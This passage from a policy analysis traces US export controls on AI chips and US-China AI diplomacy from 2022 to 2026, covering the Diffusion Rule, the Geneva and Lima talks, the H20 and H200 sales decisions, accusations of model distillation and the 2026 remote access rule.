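One commenter on the 2022 rule disputed this military case, saying that Chinese weapons mostly used older chips made in China, which US controls would hardly affect. BIS conceded that some weapons might not need the best chips but maintained that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design did. That answer supports controls on particular military projects better than it supports a nationwide limit. The case for a nationwide limit depends on two further claims: that general AI models will matter in war, and that the Chinese military can get them from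 civilian developers. The first claim was largely a forecast, while the 2020 contracts, in which the military bought mostly from private companies, lend the second some support.

### The 2024 memorandum and the December rules

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, his administration's fullest statement of AI as a national security issue. While the chip rules treated AI mainly as something to deny to China, in the memorandum Biden treated almost everything an AI industry needs as a national security concern, including foreign talent, electricity, construction permits for data centers, and protection against espionage. He told intelligence agencies to focus more on foreign threats to American AI developers and chip supply chains, and told them and the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The public text mostly refers to unnamed competitors and adversaries, but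 China was plainly the main one.

Biden also wanted limits on the government's own use of AI, and an accompanying framework barred agencies from some uses, including removing humans from decisions about nuclear weapons. The AI Safety Institute, a government testing body in the Commerce Department, was to seek voluntary tests of new models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These dangers would exist without any rivalry with China, so the administration's security concerns about AI extended beyond that rivalry.

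Biden's national security memorandum is weak evidence that national security reasons outweighed all others, because such a document would naturally give those reasons. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, delivered the day before Biden signed the memorandum, Sullivan (2024) listed geopolitical competition as a challenge alongside inequality, a weaker industrial base and climate change.

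BIS tightened the chip controls again on December 2, 2024. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* counts eight major actions. The most important for AI was a control on exports to anywhere in China of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Without it, a fast processor sits idle much of the time. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made nearly all of the world's supply, so this was another product that could be restricted by controlling a few companies' exports.

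BIS also placed controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organizations to the Entity List. It claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made tools, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes the exemptions as part of an exchange in which the Japanese and Dutch governments were expected to announce related controls. It is hard to tell how much allied cooperation reflected agreement with the security case and how much reflected pressure, because Washington had made clear that it could control the tools itself.

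### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Earlier rules had set limits on chips bound for China and countries from which they might reach China. This time BIS created a worldwide license requirement, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains, and then eased it according to the destination. The world fell into three tiers:

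- **The United States and 18 close partners**, including Japan, Britain, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, faced no national cap.
- **Most other countries**, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, each faced a cap on the total computing power they could import.
- **China and other countries under US arms embargoes** still faced a presumption of denial.

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 of them. A government that reached a security agreement with Washington could double its allowance. A buyer could also order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without it counting toward the cap.

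Large cloud companies could qualify for a general authorization to build abroad without separate licenses. In return, a company based in a top-tier country had to keep at least 75% of its advanced computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

BIS also controlled AI models for the first time. It required a license for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, if the developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model and had not published the weights. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without repeating the training, so a thief could gain the benefit of thousands of controlled chips by copying a file.

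The new cap addressed a weakness in the earlier rules. A buyer who cannot get one fast chip can often use several slower ones. A per-chip limit makes this more expensive, but only a limit on total computing power prevents it. The cap applied to this total, measured in the unit BIS had defined in 2023.

It also meant limiting countries that posed no military threat. Poland, a NATO ally, had a cap. The BIS announcement said that the changes would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI", and smuggling through third countries was a concern. But the requirement that companies keep half of their computing power at home also had an industrial purpose, which was to ensure that the largest AI data centers were in the United States.

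Most of these provisions never took effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### The argument over the growing yard

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, argues that the "small yard" of restricted technologies had become very large. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he traces the problem to Sullivan's speeches, which made computing, biotechnology and green technology matters of national security and so covered whole supply chains, including wind turbines and batteries.

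This part of the criticism overstates the scope of the chip rules. Sullivan called leadership in all three fields a security imperative, but he asked for the largest possible lead only in foundational technologies, with chips as his example. None of the four BIS rules controlled wind turbines. Triolo's criticism is better supported on computing itself. Between October 2022 and January 2025, BIS extended its controls from chips above one pair of limits to less powerful chips, memory, more machines, more companies and model weights, and finally to the whole world.

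He also objects that BIS never properly defined "advanced" technology. In 2022 it set the threshold for logic chips at 16 and 14 nanometers, when leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. Because BIS left the TPP limit at 4,800, the controls covered more of the industry's range as chips improved. By January 2025, Nvidia's newest data-center chip, the B200, had a TPP of about 36,000, more than seven times that of the A100. The A100 was by then two generations old and would have been a candidate for release under the old sliding scale, but Sullivan's policy still restricted it.

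The officials replied that they were closing workarounds. BIS gave this reason for the density limit, and the extension to Chinese subsidiaries abroad had a similar purpose. The reply is convincing for the A800 and H800. BIS had meant to deny China the computing power of an A100, Nvidia found a way to supply it, and the 2023 revision pursued the original aim without changing the TPP limit.

The need to close gaps in the 2022 rule explains less of what came later. BIS controlled high-bandwidth memory because officials had concluded that it was critical to AI, not because it was being used to evade that rule. The license requirement for model weights and the caps on chip exports to friendly countries reflected similar new judgments. Some growth in the controls was also likely from the start, because companies design the best product that the rules allow, and officials who want the largest possible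 lead tend to see that product as the next gap.

Triolo also disputes the military case for limiting overseas data centers. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he writes that companies linked to the Chinese military would not send sensitive data to foreign cloud services. That is plausible for work with classified data, but the objection is weaker when a civilian Chinese company trains a general model abroad, because the company could bring the finished model home and the military could adapt it there.

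The text of the October 2022 rule gives some support to his complaint that nobody weighed the controls' costs and benefits. Because the rule concerned a "military or foreign affairs function", BIS did not treat it as a significant regulatory action, the category that normally requires a White House review of costs and benefits. BIS also said it had not analyzed the effects on small businesses, since the law did not require it to. Companies pointed out in their comments that the 2018 act still requires officials to consider such costs. In October 2023, BIS answered that it would invite public input for its next annual report to Congress.

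## The first government talks on AI, 2023 and 2024

While BIS was widening its chip controls, American and Chinese officials also began discussing the dangers of AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. When the presidents met in Lima that November, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments issued no joint text at any of these meetings, so the public record consists of separate readouts and what participants said afterward.

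### What each government had already proposed

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out its view of military AI in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (December 2021). The ministry asked countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It said that weapons should stay under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It wanted a universal international regime, but it did not define human control, propose a way to check compliance or mention nuclear weapons.

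In the same paper, Beijing opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and called for removing "man-made barriers" in science and technology. It was already linking restraint in military AI to open access to technology ten months before BIS restricted chip exports to the whole of China.

The link was stronger in the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published in October, the month BIS tightened its chip rules. Only one sentence of the initiative is about military AI, and it repeats the call for prudence. The ministry wrote more about every country's equal right to develop AI. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct others and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also supported testing AI systems according to their risk, keeping AI under human control, and discussing a new international institution within the United Nations.

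On February 16, 2023, the State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit on military AI in The Hague. China joined 56 other governments there in a general call for responsible use, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), but it did not endorse the American declaration.

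In the declaration, the United States asked armed forces to test AI systems rigorously, train the people who use them, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence applications, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It did not ask them to give up any weapon. The measures are not legally binding, and they cover everything from weapons to payroll software. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains that even the transparency measure asks only that a country's own defense personnel be able to audit its systems. Washington was offering good practice to militaries that would use AI anyway, whereas Beijing wanted the strongest military powers to show restraint.

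The first version of the declaration also included a clause on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called a "cardinal proposal". The clause was gone by November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsements. Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks comment on each remaining measure but do not explain the deletion. The declaration had 54 endorsements by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). By then, Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, was urging Washington to double its efforts on human control of nuclear weapons.

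### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on November 15, 2023, at the Filoli estate in Woodside. Cai Qi, who ran the Communist Party's General Office, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, attended on the Chinese side. The White House named no American participant except Biden.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the leaders saw a need for government talks on "the risks of advanced AI systems" and on making AI safer. China's foreign ministry, reporting the same decision in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), listed government talks on AI among several areas of "dialogue and cooperation", next to a working group on narcotics, and did not mention risk or safety.

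This difference affected the scope of the talks, because a government that had agreed to talks on AI, but not specifically on its risks, could raise whatever it liked, including chips. Xi had already raised them at Woodside, telling Biden that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests, and that holding back Chinese technology was "nothing but a move to contain" the country's development. The White House left this complaint out of its readout and reported Biden's position that the United States would continue to prevent its advanced technology from being used to undermine its security. Neither government mentioned military AI, although both announced that their armed forces would resume high-level communication.

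The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and Wang had seemed serious at Woodside about creating an emergency channel for AI, like the Cold War hotline. Neither readout contains such a plan. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement to hold talks "modest" and said its form and substance were unclear.

Experts outside government may have helped put AI on the agenda. A participant in a track two meeting in Thailand told DefenseScoop (2024) that AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven results without such dialogues, because officials first had to become comfortable with a complicated subject. The participant had an interest in crediting track two, but the claim is plausible. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been holding one such dialogue, on AI and national security, since 2019.

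### Geneva, May 2024

The official talks took six months to arrange and lasted one day, May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior White House official for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the foreign ministry's director-general for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs. Beijing had chosen a diplomat who managed overall relations with the United States, rather than a technology specialist like the two Americans.

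The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the agencies at the table:

- **United States:** the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which includes BIS
- **China:** the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, and the office of the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission

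Neither delegation included a defense ministry or any other institution that would use AI in war, although both governments associated the technology with military power.

Washington had publicly set modest goals for the talks. An American official told reporters beforehand that they would be "an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI", including how each country defined "risk" and "safety", and that he expected no joint statement (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*).

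Afterward, each government described the meeting as constructive and reported its own complaint. The White House said it had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", without giving examples. It did not mention export controls or China's objections to them. Beijing did not mention misuse, but according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation had stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Neither side announced a second meeting.

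Two years after the meeting, four people who had attended gave the Los Angeles Times a blunter account, anonymously. They said a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. China's readout supports the part about export controls, but Beijing also reported that the two sides had exchanged views on AI's risks and on measures to govern it. The "high hopes" are also hard to reconcile with what the American official had told reporters before the meeting.

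Jake Sullivan, who had been Biden's national security advisor, gave the newspaper two reasons for the Chinese response. The first was distrust. He said Beijing naturally regarded any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The second was a different view of where AI was heading. Many American developers were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a person can. Sullivan said Chinese officials were less convinced that AGI was near or important, so warnings about losing control of it seemed abstract to them. They were more interested in spreading existing AI through the economy.

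Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubted the second explanation. He said that Chinese engineers followed American AI closely and that leaders of China's top laboratories had complained about lacking computing power. In his view, China had fallen behind but had not chosen to stay out of the race. If he is right, the Chinese delegates may have played down a danger they understood so that they could talk about the chips they wanted.

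Beijing's explanation is that the controls are a form of containment. Sullivan's call in September 2022 for the largest possible lead in advanced chips gives this some support, since a Chinese official who had read it could reasonably ask whether an American proposal on AI safety had the same purpose. But according to the American official, Washington planned only to exchange views in Geneva, not to make such a proposal. Chinese suspicion better explains why agreement was unlikely than why the delegates would not discuss the risks at length.

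Poor preparation also played a part, according to Ryan Hass, a former US official who directs Brookings' China center. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the dialogue "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the likely results. His criticism fits the record. Beijing had objected to technology restrictions in 2021, in October 2023 and at Woodside, and had never publicly agreed to limit the talks to risk, so the Americans had little reason to be surprised when Chinese delegates brought up chips.

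The two governments cooperated at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. But they held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office.

### A suspension and a refusal

Separate talks on nuclear arms control broke down in the summer of 2024. American and Chinese officials had met in Washington on November 6, 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit, and the United States wanted another round. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), Lin announced that China would "hold off" on discussing one. He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims.

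Washington had approved four arms sales to Taiwan worth just over $1 billion since the November meeting, according to figures in Liang (2024), *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. The largest, at $360 million, was for drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. A State Department spokesperson replied that China's decision "undermines strategic stability" and made an arms race more likely.

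Lin did not mention the AI dialogue, but he showed that Beijing was willing to stop security talks, even on nuclear weapons, over a dispute on another subject. Washington wanted to keep the subjects separate so that the two countries could reduce the danger of war while competing in other areas, whereas Beijing made talks depend on the state of the whole relationship. At the same press conference, Lin accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security in its chip policy.

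In September 2024, China declined to endorse a multilateral statement on AI and nuclear weapons. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that many of the nearly 100 countries at a second summit on military AI, in Seoul, adopted the statement, a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Council (2024) reported that 61 countries endorsed it, including the United States.

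### Lima, November 2024

Two months later, China accepted a similar principle in a bilateral meeting with the United States. Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Cai and Wang again attended. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry used the same words in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

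The sentence does not mention AI. It appears in a passage about AI, and both governments understood it that way, but taken literally it is a statement about who decides. It is also narrower than two earlier texts:

- **US declaration, February 2023:** human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons
- **Seoul blueprint, September 2024:** human control of "all actions" concerning their use
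- **Lima, November 2024:** human control of "the decision" to use them

The earlier texts would cover much of the work that comes before and after an order, while the Lima sentence covers only the order.

The White House also reported that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This wording probably came from the Chinese side, because China's foreign ministry had used the same English phrase in its 2021 paper. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* shows that the ministry's main readout left out both this point and the need to address AI's risks. Of the Chinese documents, only the spokesperson's overview includes them. The nuclear sentence is in all three documents, which makes it the most firmly established result of the first talks.

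Little is known about how the two sides reached the agreement. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter suggested that they had negotiated the sentence in advance and asked whether China's position had moved. Sullivan answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He declined to explain Beijing's thinking.

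The sentence was probably easier for China to accept than the Seoul blueprint because it was narrower and did not require endorsing a document other countries had drafted. It was also consistent with what China had said about human control of weapons since 2021. The United States also gave up little by agreeing, since three weeks earlier Biden's framework on government use of AI had barred agencies from removing humans from nuclear decisions.

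Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. The long-term risk, he said, was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields. He saw a simple principle as a place to start. He also distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from nuclear risk reduction, which is meant to prevent mistakes and miscalculation. The Lima sentence was a risk reduction measure, so China could agree to it without reopening the talks it had suspended in July.

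The agreement was not binding. The presidents signed nothing, and their governments did not define "human control", provide for any checks or schedule a further meeting. The agreement also did not bind the next administration politically. Donald Trump had won the presidential election 11 days earlier, and Sullivan said "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement.

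The dispute over chips continued in Lima. Xi told Biden that "small yard, high fences" was not how a major country should behave and that the United States should not use national security as a pretext to contain others. Sullivan replied through the press that the controls covered only a very small fraction of trade and that Biden's team would urge its successors to keep them. Sixteen days after the meeting, BIS tightened the chip controls again.

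During the transition, Sullivan also advised Trump's team to continue the AI dialogue. He later told the Los Angeles Times that the new administration took a more hands-off view of AI and did not seem very interested. Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks in May 2026. Xiao (2026) noted in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the two governments had not held a formal AI dialogue in the two years since Geneva.

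## Chip controls under the second Trump administration, 2025 and 2026

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he inherited chip controls meant to preserve the largest possible American lead over China. His administration still described AI as a national security issue, but it also traded controls for Chinese concessions and asked for a share of the sales revenue when it allowed exports of restricted chips.

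### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the October 2023 export limits. The government said H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

The next month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide system of licenses and caps. Companies and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS had no replacement ready, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and the gap lasted a year and a half.

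Meanwhile, export controls became part of the trade negotiations. In April, China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In late May, BIS restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after Beijing agreed to allow more rare earth exports.

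In mid-July the administration told Nvidia that it would approve H20 sales after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the bargain over magnets. He also gave the strategic reason that selling China enough chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Officials' willingness to trade the control for magnets suggests that they did not consider it indispensable. But American arms makers also need the magnets, so the trade may have served a security purpose too.

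The White House published its AI Action Plan about a week later, on July 23. The plan described a race for global dominance in AI and called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security. It recommended features that reveal the location of exported chips, as well as new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. It also proposed selling complete packages of American AI, from chips to software, to allies and partners. The plan did not explain how the H20 decision fit with denying computing power to adversaries.

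In August, Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. He said he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated it down. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for license applications. It was also hard to justify on security grounds, since a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military.

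On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including "backdoors". Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Both governments were now citing security to restrict Chinese purchases of the same chip.

### Rare earths and the affiliates rule

On September 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed an old gap in the Entity List. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary could usually buy American goods if it was a legally separate firm and not on the list itself, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and order through it. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed organizations. If two listed firms each held 25% of a third,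 for example, the rule covered the third firm as well. Exporters now had to trace a buyer's ownership as well as check its name against the list.

China responded on October 9 with new export controls that closely resembled American ones. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license to export products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the products' value. Officials would review applications case by case when the materials were for advanced chips, or for AI research with potential military uses. Beijing also adopted a 50% ownership test for subsidiaries of companies on its control lists.

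The United States had spent years extending its jurisdiction over foreign goods through the foreign direct product rule. China now claimed a similar power over a material that American companies could not easily replace. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

Trump and Xi reached a truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for one year from November 10, and China suspended its October controls for about the same period. China's April licensing requirements for rare earths stayed in place, although Beijing promised to issue licenses more freely.

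The affiliates rule is one of the clearest cases of a security control given up in a bargain. BIS had presented it as a repair to the Entity List. Six weeks later, nothing about the listed organizations had changed, but enforcing the rule now risked a shortage of magnets. Officials may still have believed that the subsidiaries were dangerous and decided that the shortage would be worse.

### The H200 decision

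The China section of the administration's National Security Strategy, released in early December 2025, deals largely with trade and calls for a balanced economic relationship centered on non-sensitive goods. The strategy lists AI among the technologies that will decide the future of military power and among those in which American standards should lead the world. The military aim is a reason to keep advanced chips from China, while the aim of setting standards is more easily read as a reason to sell them.

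On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he said other companies would get a similar opportunity. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, and the government's share of the revenue rose to 25%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the licensing terms on January 15, 2026. It moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to the limits on volume, supply and customers described earlier. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) states that the conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. Even a small US lead would meet this standard, whereas in 2022 Sullivan had wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

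BIS also exempted the January rule from Trump's order requiring agencies to repeal ten regulations for each new one, on the grounds that the rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". BIS had also cited national security to justify the nationwide ban in October 2022, which the January rule relaxed.

The 25% payment was more legally secure than the H20 arrangement. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Tom's Hardware reported that each H200 had to pass through American territory for inspection before going on to China. On January 14, Trump had imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The Constitution bars taxes on exports but not on imports, so sending the chips through the United States let the government collect its share. But the chips were only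 passing through on their way to a rival, which makes the security justification look like a legal convenience.

### The argument over H200 sales

Supporters of the sales wanted to keep China dependent on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips must rewrite and test much of it before they can switch to another brand. Each H200 sold to a Chinese company also replaces a sale by Huawei, which would use the money and the customers' experience to improve its own chips. On this view, a ban protects Huawei from foreign competition, much as a tariff would. Huang lobbied for the sales on similar grounds, and Nvidia had a large commercial interest in the result. Customers based in China brought it $7.9 billion, about 8% of its revenue, in the three months to July 26, 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy*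 (2026).

Opponents replied that the existing controls were working and that the sales would relieve a shortage. In a letter to Lutnick, the Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a House committee on competition with China's ruling Communist Party, argued that controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory had kept Chinese companies from making advanced AI chips in large numbers. It cited a report that Beijing was rationing the chipmaker SMIC's capacity to prioritize Huawei's orders. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power. Selling H200s would give part of that advantage to a country whose military buys AI from private companies.

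The two sides disagreed mainly about what Beijing would do. If it would support Huawei regardless, American sales would add to China's computing power without preventing a rival from emerging. If it let Chinese companies choose, many would probably prefer Nvidia, and Huawei would grow more slowly. The dependence argument therefore works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent, and Beijing could know that this was the strategy because Lutnick had announced it on television.

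By May 11, 2026, BIS had cleared 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Nvidia and AMD had asked for more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

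Even if all of these chips were H200s, which have a lower TPP than AMD's chips, they would total about 13.9 billion TPP. That is more than 17 times the three-year cap of 790 million TPP that Biden's Diffusion Rule set for countries such as Poland.

Hardly any H200s reached China. Nvidia said in March that it had licenses and orders, but Lutnick said later in the spring that it had not sold a single H200 to China because Beijing wanted companies to invest in domestic chips (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that Beijing had told technology companies to pause their orders. Trump said in May that China "chose not to" approve the purchases. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite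 approvals*).

By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. In a November 20 interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", who he said were trying to develop their own chips. The applications for 3.4 million H200s and Beijing's instruction to pause suggest that the Chinese government's objections are a more likely explanation than a lack of interest from Chinese companies.

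The sales could not have the effect their supporters promised, because China declined to become dependent on the chips. Opponents' fear that the sales would arm China did not come true either, because the shipments were too small. It still could if Beijing changed its mind, since Bessent said he did not expect the H200 policy to change.

### From chips to models

While officials argued over hardware, security concerns spread to the AI models themselves, specifically to distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a powerful model many questions, collects the answers and trains a cheaper model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need a copy of the original model or the computing power used to train it. Chip controls cannot stop this because only text crosses the border.

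American companies raised the alarm before the government did. In January 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a single busy programmer might send, and this helps explain why such a campaign is hard to detect.

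The US government adopted the accusation in April 2026, when the White House science office said that organizations based mainly in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale. American officials accused China of distillation again in September. China has denied the accusations.

The companies can see which accounts sent the questions, but outsiders cannot easily check who controlled those accounts or how much the answers improved a Chinese model. The companies also have a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying them. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, so the complaint is about permission and scale. The main security worry is that a distilled copy may acquire much of the original's skill without its safeguards against misuse. Officials who speak of theft usually mean both commercial injury and military danger, which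 are difficult to separate here.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also get around the chip controls through remote access, by renting time on chips in someone else's data center. BIS released a rule against this on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warned that rented chips could train or run models for military and intelligence work. Its examples were weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. It called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" because Chinese companies already needed a license to obtain the same chips anywhere in the world.

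The rule's main provision is an end-use control on AI chips and on the servers that contain them. An exporter needs a license if it knows that they are going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". This figure is the sum of the TPP of all the chips those companies can use there. For an H100 or H200, the calculation goes as follows:

- Each chip performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
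- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758.
- A data center can therefore provide 757 of these chips without a license, and the 758th takes it over the limit.

National Law Review did the same calculation for other chips. The faster the chip, the fewer it takes.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
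| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP, or 750,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, is low for a rule about advanced models. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer using a typical 40% of the capacity allowed by the limit would need more than ten years to perform that many. But BIS also wanted to restrict the running of finished models, and a higher limit would have let Chinese companies gather a large amount of computing power from many medium-sized suppliers.

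A data center has to add up the computing power it rents to all its covered customers. Suppose that one in Malaysia rents 500 H200s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese retailer and 300 to a startup in Beijing. Neither customer reaches the limit alone, but together their 800 chips provide about 12.7 million TPP (800 × 15,832), so the data center needs a license. Splitting the chips between two buildings that share their work as a single system would not change this, because BIS counts such "linked data centers" as one, even when the link is only digital. If two unconnected companies each served one of the customers, however, both would be below the limit.

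The Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese because the rule is based on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. It covers companies whose ultimate parent is in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, as well as work done for those companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that renting to a non-Chinese firm can require a license if that firm is training a model for a Chinese one.

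To enforce this, BIS relies on sellers to check their customers' customers. A company that sells chips to a foreign data center must obtain the results of the data center's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data center does not provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt.

The operator of a data center that already has its chips needs a license when the data center begins serving Chinese companies above the limit, even if the operator took no part in importing the chips. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

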